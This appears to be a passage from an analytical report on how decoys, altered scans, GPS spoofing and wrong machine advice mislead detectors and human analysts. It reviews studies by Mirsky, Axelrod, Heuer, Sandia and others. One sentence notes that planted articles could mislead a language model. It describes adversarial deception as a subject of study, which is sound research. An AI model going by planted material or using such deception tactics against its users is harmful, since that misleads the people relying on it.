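In a partial test from mammography, Zhou and colleagues (2021) altered mammograms to change a cancer-detection program's answers. The program misclassified 69% of the altered images that it had classified correctly before the alteration. Five breast radiologists who looked for the alterations each spotted between 29% and 71% of them. People can therefore catch some images that fool a machine, but their success varies widely.

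Human review intended as a safeguard can introduce errors when a deception fools people but not software. For example, a vehicle painted to match a field may be invisible in an ordinary photograph but obvious in a heat image. If software flags the vehicle from the heat image, an analyst who checks the photograph may see an empty field and wrongly dismiss the alert. The analyst needs to check the heat image instead, or at least know that the alert came from it.

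### A detector among decoys

Decoys are the hardest of these cases because more review does not help much. In an invented example, an army has 100 real vehicles and 60 decoys. A detector flags 90 of the real vehicles and 54 of the decoys.

| | Real vehicles | Decoys | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the field | 100 | 60 | 62.5% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 54 | 62.5% |
| Flagged, then accepted by an analyst who accepts 80% of each | 72 | 43 | 62.5% |
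| Flagged, then passed by a second sensor | 81 | 11 | 88% |

The detector finds 90% of the real vehicles and 90% of the decoys, so it is good at finding things that look like vehicles and useless at telling real ones from fakes. An analyst who looks at the same picture and accepts both at the same rate leaves the share unchanged, and also loses 18 real vehicles. The second sensor, perhaps one that measures heat or radar reflections, passes 90% of the real vehicles it checks but only 20% of the decoys. In terms of odds:

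(100 / 60) × (0.90 / 0.90) × (0.90 / 0.20) = 7.5

Odds of 7.5 to 1 are a probability of 88%. The middle fraction is the detector's contribution, and it equals 1, so the detector doesn't change the odds. The last fraction is the second sensor's contribution, which depends on how differently that sensor responds to real vehicles and decoys. If it passed 90% of both, it wouldn't change the odds either.

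The calculation assumes that the second sensor's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, and that the opponent hasn't prepared for it. If the opponent puts heaters in its decoys and 60% of them pass the second sensor, the share of real vehicles falls to 71%. If it leaves the decoys unchanged but builds 300 instead of 60, the share falls to 60%. Past prevalence is a poor guide because the opponent decides how many decoys to build. Ordinary test results don't help either, since a detector that rarely flags an empty field may flag almost every decoy.

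During NATO's air campaign in 1999, Yugoslav forces in Kosovo set out dummy tanks, guns and bridges. NATO estimated during the campaign that it had destroyed about 120 tanks, then lowered the figure to 93 after a review. *Newsweek* reported in 2000 that investigators on the ground had found only 14. The gap doesn't measure how well the decoys worked, because pilots may have counted some tanks twice and Yugoslav troops could have towed wrecks away.

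Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* in August 2022 that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks. They had an obvious interest in advertising the success, but the claim is plausible. In both wars the decoys had to fool people looking at pictures or through cameras, so their success doesn't show how often similar decoys would fool a current detector.

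### Saving a trick for a crisis

A wooden decoy launcher is cheap, and if the enemy recognizes one as fake, the next may still work. Other deceptions can probably be used only once. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when a government should use something it may lose by using, such as a double agent, a broken code or a sudden change in standard procedure. He concluded that it should wait until the stakes are high enough to justify the risk, and then use it.

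He illustrated this with a die, where the number rolled stands for the stakes. A player who accepts any roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or more raises the average to $8.25, but waiting for a six loses $3 because the extra rolls cost more than they add to the payoff. These figures fit a game that costs an average of $3.50 a roll and pays $3 for each spot on the final roll.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret weaknesses in computer systems. The value V of such a resource to its owner is

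V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

Here p is the chance that the stakes in a given year reach the owner's threshold for using the resource, and G is the average stakes when they do. S (Stealth) is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the owner uses it now, and P (Persistence) is that chance if the owner does not. The discount rate w, which they set at 0.9, makes later gains worth less than present ones.

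Suppose an army has discovered camouflage that defeats a rival's detector. In most years hiding its vehicles is worth 1 unit, but in a crisis, which happens one year in 20, it is worth 100. If the army uses the camouflage, there is a 20% chance it will still work the following year.

| Chance that unused camouflage still works next year | Value if used every year | Value if saved for a crisis |
|---|---|---|
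| 95% | 7.3 | 28.0 |
| 30% | 7.3 | 6.8 |

In the top row, the army should wait, even though the camouflage has only about a 51% chance of still working when the first crisis comes. Until then, the detector will perform perfectly against that army's vehicles. The agency could verify thousands of its outputs and find no errors, but it could not use the rule of three to bound the error rate in the crisis, because the army would not have used the camouflage in any of the sampled cases.

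The bottom row could describe an agency that replaces or retrains its detector often, if the changes remove old weaknesses. The army then does better to use the camouflage at once, while it still works. In this example, waiting is better only if the camouflage has more than about a 35% chance of surviving each year. Frequent retraining may therefore both fix known errors and give an adversary less reason to save new ones for a crisis. This is an inference from the model, and the drawback is that analysts would have to learn how a new tool behaves each time.

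The model rests on the strong assumptions that the deceiver knows the present stakes and how often each level of stakes occurs, can estimate both chances of survival, and cares only about the average gain. It also treats the stakes as independent of the decision to deceive. That seems wrong for some wars, since an army that believes it can hide an invasion force may invade partly for that reason. Crises also tend to follow one another, and Axelrod notes that a simple threshold need not be the best rule in a broader class of models, where what happens next depends on the present state.

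The historical cases are not a very strong test of the model. Axelrod and Iliev explain the early use of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, partly by its low Persistence, because it relied on four undiscovered software flaws. But they also report that outsiders rediscovered only 3% to 5% of a large set of browser flaws within three years. At that rate, all four of Stuxnet's flaws would have had at least an 81% chance of staying secret for three years. The Iranian cyberattack on the oil company Saudi Aramco had little Stealth, which in the model is a reason to wait, so Axelrod and Iliev attribute its haste to high stakes. But the model can fit almost any timing if the stakes can be chosen after the event.

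Still, the model explains a difference between kinds of deception. It predicts that armies will use wooden decoy launchers all the time, because exposing one does not ruin the rest, but will hold back a double agent, because a single large lie would expose the agent. It also suggests an exception in peacetime. If a secret is as likely to leak in a quiet year as in a busy one, its owner loses more by waiting through a long peace, and may prefer to use it for something like misleading a rival's defence planners.

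Axelrod drew two conclusions that apply directly to machine-assisted analysis. Leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large, and better observation technology may increase the potential for deception. People who trust what they see have more to lose from a false picture, and the same should be true of an agency that has come to rely on a detector with an excellent record.

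### Evidence that fits expectations

An opponent also has to decide what to make the analyst believe. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, used research on perception and judgment to conclude that reinforcing what a target already believes is far easier than changing the target's mind. People notice what they expect, fit new information into their existing view, and find reasons to dismiss what does not fit. Intelligence analysts may be especially prone to this because they start work while the evidence is vague and then receive more in small pieces, none striking enough to make them start again.

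Heuer's evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments, and he admits that it is hard to prove that a particular bias caused a particular historical mistake. He also cites Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where it was tried, and 79% of the cases exploited what the target already believed. Some warning was available to the target in every case. The success rate is probably too high, because historians take more interest in deceptions that succeeded than in those that failed.

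Heuer describes how British intelligence secretly turned several German agents during the Second World War. It then tried to discredit one of them so that the others would look more reliable, but the Germans kept believing he was loyal however blatantly he behaved. Heuer also describes experiments in which people kept an impression after learning that the evidence for it was false. An agency that withdraws a faulty machine-written summary should therefore not assume that its analysts have stopped believing it.

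Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that a brigade is still at its base, which is odds of 4 to 1. Software then detects rows of vehicles there. If it would always detect them when the brigade is at the base, but only 5% of the time when the brigade is gone, the detection multiplies the odds by 20 and the analyst should be 99% sure. But if the brigade would certainly leave decoys behind when it moved, the software would report vehicles in either case and the probability should stay at 80%. If there is a 50% chance that it would leave decoys, the probability should be 88%.

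The software may have identified every vehicle shape correctly, and checking its work more carefully would not reveal the mistake. The analyst has to ask how likely the same picture would be if the brigade had gone. More generally, Heuer advises analysts to list several explanations and judge each piece of evidence by how well it distinguishes between them. He also advises them to consider what they would expect to see but have not seen, which at the base might be fuel deliveries or fresh tracks.

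A language model can help an analyst list explanations, but it could repeat the Curveball mistake if an opponent planted twenty articles saying the brigade was at home. Mulligan expects such material to make human sources more valuable as a check on technical ones. That is plausible when the human source has separate access to the truth. It is less reassuring if the source is one of the AI-assisted fabricators he also describes, or got the story from the same articles.

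### Radiologists and altered scans

Medicine has no regular adversary, but researchers have simulated one. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues trained a generative network to add tumours to three-dimensional lung scans or remove them. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that anyone had altered them. A program that had won a million-dollar competition for detecting lung cancer also analysed the scans.

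| | Radiologist, 2 years | Radiologist, 5 years | Radiologist, 7 years | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added: diagnosed as cancer, out of 30 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cancer removed: passed as clear, out of 30 | 28 | 27 | 26 | 26 |
| Unaltered, with cancer: diagnosed as cancer, out of 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unaltered, healthy: diagnosed as cancer, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The radiologists read genuine scans very accurately but misread nearly all of the altered ones. The software failed on almost the same share of altered scans, so it would usually have confirmed the error of a radiologist who used it as a second opinion. Their errors were correlated because both relied on the same altered scan.

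Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The warning seems to have helped with added cancers, for which the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 70%. The reported rate for removed cancers fell from 96% to 90%, but the warning may have made no difference, because the counts in the table put the rate for radiologists at 90% beforehand. Training likewise reduced commission errors among Skitka's students, but not omission errors. People can look harder at a suspicious nodule, but a removed nodule leaves nothing to draw their attention.

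The warned radiologists also claimed that a cancer had been removed in 5 of 23 judgments where none had been, and correctly identified a removal in 2 of 30. Only two of their seven claims were right, and both came from the same radiologist. These are small numbers from three people, but there is no sign in them that the warning made the group better at telling removed cancers from healthy tissue.

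More recent work used entirely synthetic images. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them generated. Before revealing the study's purpose, the researchers asked the radiologists whether they had noticed anything unusual about a set that included images made with ChatGPT. Seven of the 17 (41%) mentioned that some were artificial. Once they knew that some images were generated, the radiologists classified 75% correctly on average, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%.

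AI or Not, a company that sells detection software, mistakenly describes the result as a rise in accuracy from 41% to 75%. The first figure is a share of radiologists and the second is a share of images. The study shows that most of the radiologists didn't raise the possibility of fakes until someone told them, and that they could then identify many of them, but not how much the warning improved their accuracy.

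Years of experience made no difference to how well radiologists spotted the synthetic X-rays, though specialists in bones and joints did better than others. In the pretend-AI mammography experiment, by contrast, long experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions. Recognizing disease is probably a different skill from recognizing a generated image. The lead researcher, Mickael Tordjman, said the fakes often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones and very symmetrical lungs. Radiologists could learn such signs, but a better generator might remove them.

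The most likely lesson for imagery analysts is that experts will rarely notice a well-made alteration unprompted, and their software may also miss it. The 99% and 96% figures should not carry over, because they depend on one generator and one kind of tumour, and intelligence analysts may be more used than radiologists to considering whether someone is deceiving them.

### Pilots and false positions

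Pilots do face interference with satellite navigation. The International Air Transport Association and the European Union's aviation safety agency reported in June 2025 that the number of times aircraft lost satellite navigation signals rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Signal loss is a form of denial, and the crew can usually detect it. False signals, known as spoofing, are more deceptive because the receiver keeps working but shows the wrong position. OPSGROUP, an association of people who run international flights, reported that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by that August.

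Those counts show how common the problem is, but not how many crews noticed it or how quickly. Testing whether it helps to brief crews about an affected region would take a simulator experiment that compared briefed and unbriefed crews.

Crews have better means of checking than most analysts. They can compare the satellite position with radio beacons, a controller's radar, and an inertial system that tracks the aircraft's movements without outside signals. A sudden jump in the clock is another clue. But on some aircraft the satellite receiver corrects the inertial system, so a false signal can make both positions wrong. Looking for disagreements between instruments, as Mosier suggests, then fails because the two positions agree.

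Spoofing can also damage trust in equipment that nobody meant to attack. Terrain warning systems use the aircraft's position, so a false position can trigger an urgent order to climb when the aircraft is far above any mountain. OPSGROUP warned that crews who hear many such false warnings may ignore a real one. The interference would then cause an accident by making pilots distrust a correct warning.

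### Rejecting good evidence

Analysts can make the same mistake. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed military plans reached an enemy before an attack. The recipients believed all five sets of fake plans and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fakes. If they had believed six of the ten at random, a result this bad would come up about one time in 40. The sample is biased, however. Whaley was studying surprise and deception, so his collection was less likely to include a genuine plan that leaked, was believed and led to a well-prepared defence.

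Israeli military intelligence made a similar error in November 1977, when it judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack. Heuer thinks analysts are drawn to deception as an explanation because it is orderly, fits their view of the enemy, and can be supported by almost any evidence. He also doubts that telling analysts to be more alert to deception will help much. Analysts who distrust all the evidence fall back on what they already believed, and if the opponent has been feeding them what they expect, they will end up discarding the true evidence.

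In the decoy example, an analyst who knows that many alerts are decoys and rejects half of all alerts at random discards 45 real vehicles. The share of real vehicles among the remaining alerts is still 62.5%.

A suspicious expert's rejections are even less reliable when fakes are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is fake, and a warned expert correctly classifies 75% of genuine images and 75% of fakes, roughly as the radiologists did. Out of 100,000 images, the expert will catch 75 fakes and reject 24,975 genuine images, so only one rejection in 334 will be correct. AI or Not says that its software caught every synthetic X-ray in a test and classified 95% of all the images correctly. If half of the test images were genuine, the software must have wrongly flagged one genuine image in ten. At one fake in 1,000, only about 1% of its alerts would be correct. These are the seller's figures, but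 even if they are accurate, they would not justify discarding every image the software flags.

Even obvious fakes can cause errors. Mirsky and colleagues showed one of their radiologists ten scans with crudely pasted tumours and ten with real ones. The radiologist caught all ten fakes but also called three of the real tumours fake. In a clinic, three patients with cancer could have gone untreated as a result.

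Agencies may already lean towards this kind of caution. Pierson describes analysts who are personally accountable for their judgments and hold software to a higher standard than people, expecting it to be accurate, explainable and resistant to manipulation. This higher standard may be wise where an opponent has a reason to interfere, but it is harder to defend for counting lorries at a port when no one has a motive to disguise them.

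Heuer proposed that when a question is too large for one analyst, a small specialist staff should argue that deception is occurring, while others keep making the best case for taking the evidence at face value. He did not want the staff to become a permanent devil's advocate. Analysts working on smaller questions would still have to consider both possibilities themselves.

The remedy for altered images is more mechanical. Both Mirsky's team and the X-ray researchers recommend that equipment attach a digital signature when it takes a picture, so that software can later tell whether anyone has changed it. A valid signature would protect an agency against tampering on its own network and give analysts a good reason to stop worrying about it. But signatures would not expose decoys, because a satellite's photograph of a wooden launcher would also carry a valid one.

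## Experiments with image analysts and military trainees

A few research teams have tested people closer to intelligence work than pilots and clinicians are, including radar-image analysts in the Israeli Air Force, nuclear specialists at an American weapons laboratory, and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. A machine's output generally shifted these people's judgments in the directions that the medical and aviation experiments would suggest, but it is harder to tell whether the shifts were too large.

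### Radar analysts and marked targets

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar echoes received by a moving aircraft or satellite. These images look little like photographs and are difficult to interpret, so software that marks likely targets is attractive. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (2007), Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested how such marks affected 12 expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force.

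Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, both targets and distractors, and the analysts clicked on everything they took for a target. In three blocks of 12 images, red rectangles marked some of the objects. The researchers told the analysts the marks' positive predictive value (the share of marked objects that were real targets), which was 80% in one block, 50% in another and 33% in the third. Each block had an unmarked counterpart made of mirror images, so the researchers could compare each analyst's aided and unaided work on equally difficult pictures.

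| Marked objects that were real targets | Hit rate with marks | Hit rate without marks | False alarm rate with marks | False alarm rate without marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 27.3% | 17.7% |
| 50% | 68.6% | 69.1% | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| 33% | 52.4% | 65.9% | 20.8% | 25.8% |

With the most reliable marks, hits rose by 13.4 percentage points and false alarms by 9.6. With the least reliable, hits fell by 13.5 points and false alarms by about 5. Marks that were right half the time had almost no effect. Because hits and false alarms rose or fell together, Setter and colleagues conclude that reliability changed the analysts' criterion, not their d′. Calculated from the average rates, the criterion c fell from 0.37 to 0.03 with the most reliable marks and rose from 0.12 to 0.38 with the least reliable.

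The evidence that d′ stayed the same is weaker. The paper subtracts unaided from aided performance for hits and false alarms but does the reverse for d′, so its d′ differences of −0.208 with the best marks and −0.251 with the worst are gains. Calculating d′ from the average rates gives a gain of only 0.04 with the best marks and a loss of 0.19 with the worst. With 12 analysts, a modest change in either direction could easily go undetected. The statistical test could also detect only whether the change in d′ depended on reliability, so it would have missed a benefit that was the same at all three levels.

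Much of the 13.4-point gain in hit rate depends on one low unaided score. Without marks, analysts did much worse on the pictures from the 80% block than on the others, and with marks, their hit rates in the 80% and 50% blocks were nearly the same. The reported p-value for the effect on false alarms was just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Even if the criterion did shift as much as it seems to have, the analysts may have been right to shift it. A mark multiplies the odds that an object is a target by

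[v / (1 − v)] × [(1 − p) / p]

Here v is the share of marks that are correct and p is the share of all objects that are targets. If half the objects were targets, marks in the 80%, 50% and 33% blocks would multiply the odds that an object is a target by 4, 1 and 0.5. A careful analyst would accept marked objects more readily in the 80% block, ignore the marks in the 50% block, and treat them as mild evidence against a target in the 33% block. If only a third of the objects were targets, the multipliers would be 8, 2 and 1. The marks in the 33% block would then carry no information, and the analysts would have lost hits by reacting to them.

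Setter and colleagues do not report the share of targets or separate marked from unmarked objects, so the experiment can't establish that experts relied on the tool more than they should have. It is still good evidence that experts respond to what they know about a tool's reliability.

An agency may also struggle to give its analysts the information that the analysts in the experiment had. Setter and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers provide valid assessments of a system's reliability, but the share of marks that are correct would change with the number of targets and decoys in the area. They also suggest giving each mark its own confidence level. They expect analysts would then relax their criterion mainly for the objects most likely to be targets, and so gain hits without many more false alarms. They did not test this, and it would work only if the confidence levels were accurate.

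### Letters and blue boxes

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory known mainly for nuclear weapons work, has studied a similar problem in international nuclear safeguards, the checks on whether countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Safeguards staff search satellite images, surveillance footage and public photographs, and missing a sign of a weapons programme could be very serious.

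*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments at Sandia that used a much simpler task. Online workers looked at cloudy grey images and decided whether each contained a T with a centred crossbar, among similar shapes whose crossbars were off centre. In four of the experiments, a simulated machine drew a blue box around any shape it supposedly identified as a T. The task is very different from analysing images of nuclear sites, but anyone could check a box by looking inside it, and the researchers could control exactly when the machine was wrong.

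The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or judged fewer than 60% of the images correctly, which left 37, 208, 587, 303 and 300 participants in the five experiments. The 37 in the first experiment worked without a machine and found about 74% of the Ts. The table shows results from the next two experiments, for machines that were right on 70%, 80% and 90% of images.

| Machine's errors and participants' responses | 70% accurate | 80% accurate | 90% accurate |
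|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed errors: false boxes rejected | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Mixed errors: missed Ts found | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Only false boxes: false boxes rejected | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Only missed Ts: missed Ts found | 48% | 43% | 37% |

(These percentages are not comparable with the 80% in the Israeli study, which is the share of marks that were correct. In the Sandia experiments, accuracy also counts images that the machine correctly left unmarked.)

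People were much better at rejecting a false box than at finding a T the machine had missed. They had to look at only one letter to reject a box, but had to search the whole image to find an unmarked T. The same difference should exist for an imagery analyst, who can zoom in on a marked vehicle in seconds but may need to search many square kilometres for an unmarked one.

Participants in the mixed-error experiment were also less likely to find a T that the machine had missed than the unaided group were to find a T. This comparison probably understates the harm, because the mixed-error participants should have been better at finding Ts than the unaided group. Matzen and colleagues recruited them from workers with a record of high-quality work, after more than a third of the unaided group had answered carelessly or performed too poorly to include.

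The same change in recruitment makes one of the more encouraging results doubtful. With a machine that was right on only half the images, participants judged 87% of images correctly, compared with 80% for the unaided group. Matzen and colleagues take this as evidence that even a poor model can help with a difficult search, but some of the gain may come from having better workers. In the later experiments, which did not require a strong work record, overall accuracy with a 70% accurate machine was between 80% and 91%, and mostly below 88%. Some correct answers were also lucky, because a participant who believed a box on the wrong letter would answer "present" and be right if there was a T elsewhere.

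Matzen and colleagues also conclude that people are less likely to notice a machine's errors when the errors are rare. The mixed-error experiment supports this for false boxes, which participants rejected significantly less often when the machine was 95% accurate than when it was 50% accurate. The rest of the evidence is mixed. When the machine made only one kind of error, the declines in the table were not statistically significant, and in some later conditions people caught more false boxes with a 90% accurate machine than with a 70% accurate one. In the mixed-error experiment, the 90% accurate machine made only four errors of each kind per person, so missing one error changed a participant's score for that kind by 25 percentage points.

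The averages also hide large differences between people. In the last three experiments, the standard deviation of the scores for rejecting false boxes was often between 40 and 48 points. The maximum possible is about 50, which would occur if half the participants scored 0% and half scored 100%. Many people must therefore have checked nearly every box, while many others checked hardly any. In the version with only false boxes, five of the roughly 30 participants in one group accepted all or nearly all of them when the machine was 70% accurate, and 11 in a group of similar size did so when it was 90% accurate.

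A professional analyst would presumably check the machine's output, which would help a great deal with false boxes but less with missed targets. When the machine's only errors were misses, participants who overlooked the T spent about as long on the image as those who found it. Most of those who overlooked it seem to have searched and failed, so some of their omission errors were probably not due to complacency.

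### What people were told to look for

In the last two experiments, Matzen and colleagues changed the final screen of instructions. The figures below are simple averages across the three levels of machine accuracy.

| Final instruction | Missed Ts found | False boxes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Categorise all images accurately | 26% | 43% |
| Images with a T matter most | 31% | 49% |
| Images without a T matter most | 42% | 57% |
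| Look out for any machine error | 37% | 59% |
| Look out for missed Ts | 31% | 43% |
| Look out for false boxes | 29% | 47% |

Warning people about a particular kind of error did not make them significantly better at catching it. A general warning about machine errors helped them catch both kinds, compared with asking them to be accurate, but they still overlooked more than 60% of the Ts that the machine missed.

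People found the most missed Ts when the instructions emphasised images without a T. They spent longer on images without a box, and seem to have taken the instruction as a reason to search them more carefully. If imagery analysts respond similarly, making someone responsible for declaring an area clear may work better than reminding them that the detector sometimes misses launchers. The finding is only suggestive, because the researchers had expected that people might interpret the instruction in one of two ways, and analysts might not interpret it as these participants did.

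Matzen and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had little reason to try hard. Each participant received $2, with no feedback and no bonus for accuracy. A survey of earlier studies found the strongest automation bias under these conditions, so the percentages should not carry over to analysts. The difficulty of finding what a machine has missed seems more likely to carry over, because it comes from having to search the whole image.

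### Cooling towers for experts and novices

The Sandia team also used photographs of real structures. Participants looked among windmills, smokestacks and other tall objects for hyperboloid cooling towers, the wide, curved towers at many nuclear power stations. A simulated machine was right on 80% of the images.

With the letters, false boxes had reduced online workers' accuracy only when the machine was at its most accurate. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that with the cooling towers, false boxes reduced accuracy at the 80% level too. People know what a T looks like, but someone who is unsure what a cooling tower looks like can examine a false box and still believe the machine.

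The researchers then gave the task to nuclear fuel specialists at Sandia. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report that correct outputs helped both the specialists and the novices. Wrong outputs made the novices less accurate than they were without help, but did not make the experts less accurate. The experts were still better at rejecting a false box than at finding an unmarked tower, but they found unmarked towers about as often as they found towers without help.

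This fits the evidence that automation bias is weaker when experts do work they know. It is also the closest of these comparisons to an imagery analyst looking for a familiar kind of site. But the paper calls the comparison a small case study, describes the experts only as "a small number", and charts the results without giving exact rates or sample sizes. With so few experts, a moderate harm could go undetected. The experts also differed from the novices in more than knowledge. They worked at the same laboratory as the researchers and may have taken the task more seriously than the novices, who did it online for a small payment.

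The result also conflicts with that of the experienced British screening readers, who found far fewer cancers when their software failed to mark them. One possible reason is that a cooling tower is obvious to anyone who knows the shape, while a small tumour is hard even for a specialist to see. Expertise may protect people less when they have to search for the target than when they can recognise it at a glance. If so, an analyst should resist a false label on a familiar launcher fairly well but could still miss a camouflaged one that the detector had not marked.

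Gastelum and colleagues also expect the protection to weaken when a safeguards expert has to assess unfamiliar equipment, because the expert may then respond more like a novice. Imagery analysts could be in that position whenever an opponent fields a new weapon.

In *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues conclude that the experts' results with towers resembled the results with letters, whereas the novices did much worse and relied more on the machine for the hardest images. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, a separate comparison of the two tasks by Divis, Howell and colleagues (2022), found different patterns of performance and recommends testing a tool in the setting where people will use it. This is good advice for satellite imagery, because switching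 from letters to towers was enough to change which machine errors misled people.

Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting detectors to produce more false alarms and fewer misses, because people can correct false alarms more easily than misses. They expect an analyst's coworkers and senior staff to catch any false alarms the analyst accepts. That may be right for safeguards work on a limited number of sites, but it is less convincing when targets are so rare that nearly every alert is already false. The letter experiments do not test that case, since at least 60% of their images contained a target.

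Sandia has also studied experts who work with text. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) examined how automated suggestions affect derivative classifiers, the technical experts who review documents for classified information. They were more confident when they accepted an interactive model's wrong suggestion than when they correctly rejected it. An agency that double-checked only the judgments its staff felt unsure about could therefore miss errors caused by the software. This task is closer to an analyst's work with documents than a search for letters is. However, reviewers can check a document against written rules, and no such rules exist for judging what a foreign government intends.

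### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested how future army officers respond to wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets identified aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice trials and learned after each whether they had been right. They then identified ten more aircraft, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

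After most answers, the cadets received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers described some of these advisers as having had extensive testing and training, and others as still undergoing it. They randomized whether each recommendation was correct.

The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024.

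| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier tasks analysed | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an adjusted share of easier tasks with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates in the second row come from the paper's tables, but its text gives 6.5% and 11.6% and does not explain the difference. Both pairs are weak measures of judgment because they count every switch, whether the person corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer.

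The results for wrong advice are more informative. They cover only the easier tasks, in which all three features of the aircraft were visible and people could check the advice against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. The figures in the last row are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI, and beliefs about AI. Their 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the difference between the groups is probably real.

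Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed "algorithm aversion", meaning that they rejected correct advice, in about 45% of tasks. This figure is probably far too high. The researchers say they analysed only tasks in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they seem to have included nearly all the cadets' easier tasks with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier tasks, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of such tasks is about 524 (236 × 5 × 4/9), and the paper analysed 516.

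About half of those 516 tasks, or 258, would have come with correct advice. The paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice, which would be 89% of those tasks. The most likely explanation is that many of these cadets had already chosen the AI's correct answer, so they had nothing to change. If so, the experiment does not support the paper's conclusion that people rejected good advice much more often than they followed bad advice.

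### Were the cadets better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated than the public's, and suggest that military education and experience with AI may be the reason. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. The public's practice score of 52% is about what people would get by guessing between two answers. The cadets scored 77%, so they had much better reason to keep their first answer.

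Suppose a person is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability r, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or enemy, the odds that the adviser is right are

[r × (1 − a)] / [a × (1 − r)]

These odds are better than even whenever r is greater than a. A typical member of the public who believes the adviser is right 70% of the time should put the adviser's chance of being right in a disagreement at 68%, and should switch to the adviser's answer. A typical cadet with the same belief about the adviser should put that chance at 41% and keep the original answer.

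The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, but five trials are a very poor measure of skill. If everyone in the public sample had been equally good at the task, chance alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 22 points, and the actual figure was 25. Most of the variation in their scores was therefore noise, so adjusting for practice scores probably removed only part of the difference in skill between the groups.

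The three-year gap between the two surveys is a further problem, because chatbots came into wide use during it. Kahn and colleagues accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI must reflect this. They argue that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task did not change and the average person's knowledge of AI has probably not changed much. People's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice, which is weak evidence against the gap as an explanation and equally against the idea that education in AI protected the cadets.

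The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets all attended the US military academy at West Point, while the public sample came from countries as different as Sweden, Japan and Russia. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample. The researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and fewer than half completed the survey.

The best evidence for calibration is that the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%), since it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system. The public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets were also more sceptical of AI in general. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the opposite was true of the public.

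However, because the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, the adviser with extensive testing was no more likely to be right. The cadets responded to a cue that was reasonable but didn't predict accuracy in the experiment. To find out whether they could match their trust to a system's real accuracy, the researchers would have needed to make the extensively tested adviser more accurate and see whether the cadets' final answers improved.

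The experiment is still useful evidence that wrong advice misleads people with military training, though perhaps less than it misleads the public. Kahn and colleagues call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The Israeli study, 18 years earlier, examined how machine marks affected analysts but did not establish whether the analysts over-relied on the marks. The cadets could not make omission errors, because they had to identify an aircraft before seeing any advice. Answering first may also have made them less likely to follow the AI than an analyst who sees a label as soon as the image opens.

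### The conditions these studies varied

These studies mostly varied how often the machine was wrong and tested very few of the conditions that distinguish intelligence work from medicine and aviation.

| | Setter and colleagues | Matzen and colleagues | Gastelum and colleagues, cooling towers | Kahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target prevalence | Not varied | Not varied on purpose, at least 60% of images | Not varied | Not varied |
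| Machine errors | 20%, 50% or 67% of marks wrong | 5% to 50% of images wrong, with different mixes of errors | 20% of images wrong | Advice wrong about half the time |
| Time pressure | No limit reported | No limit | No limit reported | 10 or 7 seconds, with no separate results |
| Feedback | None reported | None | None reported | For everyone, in practice only |
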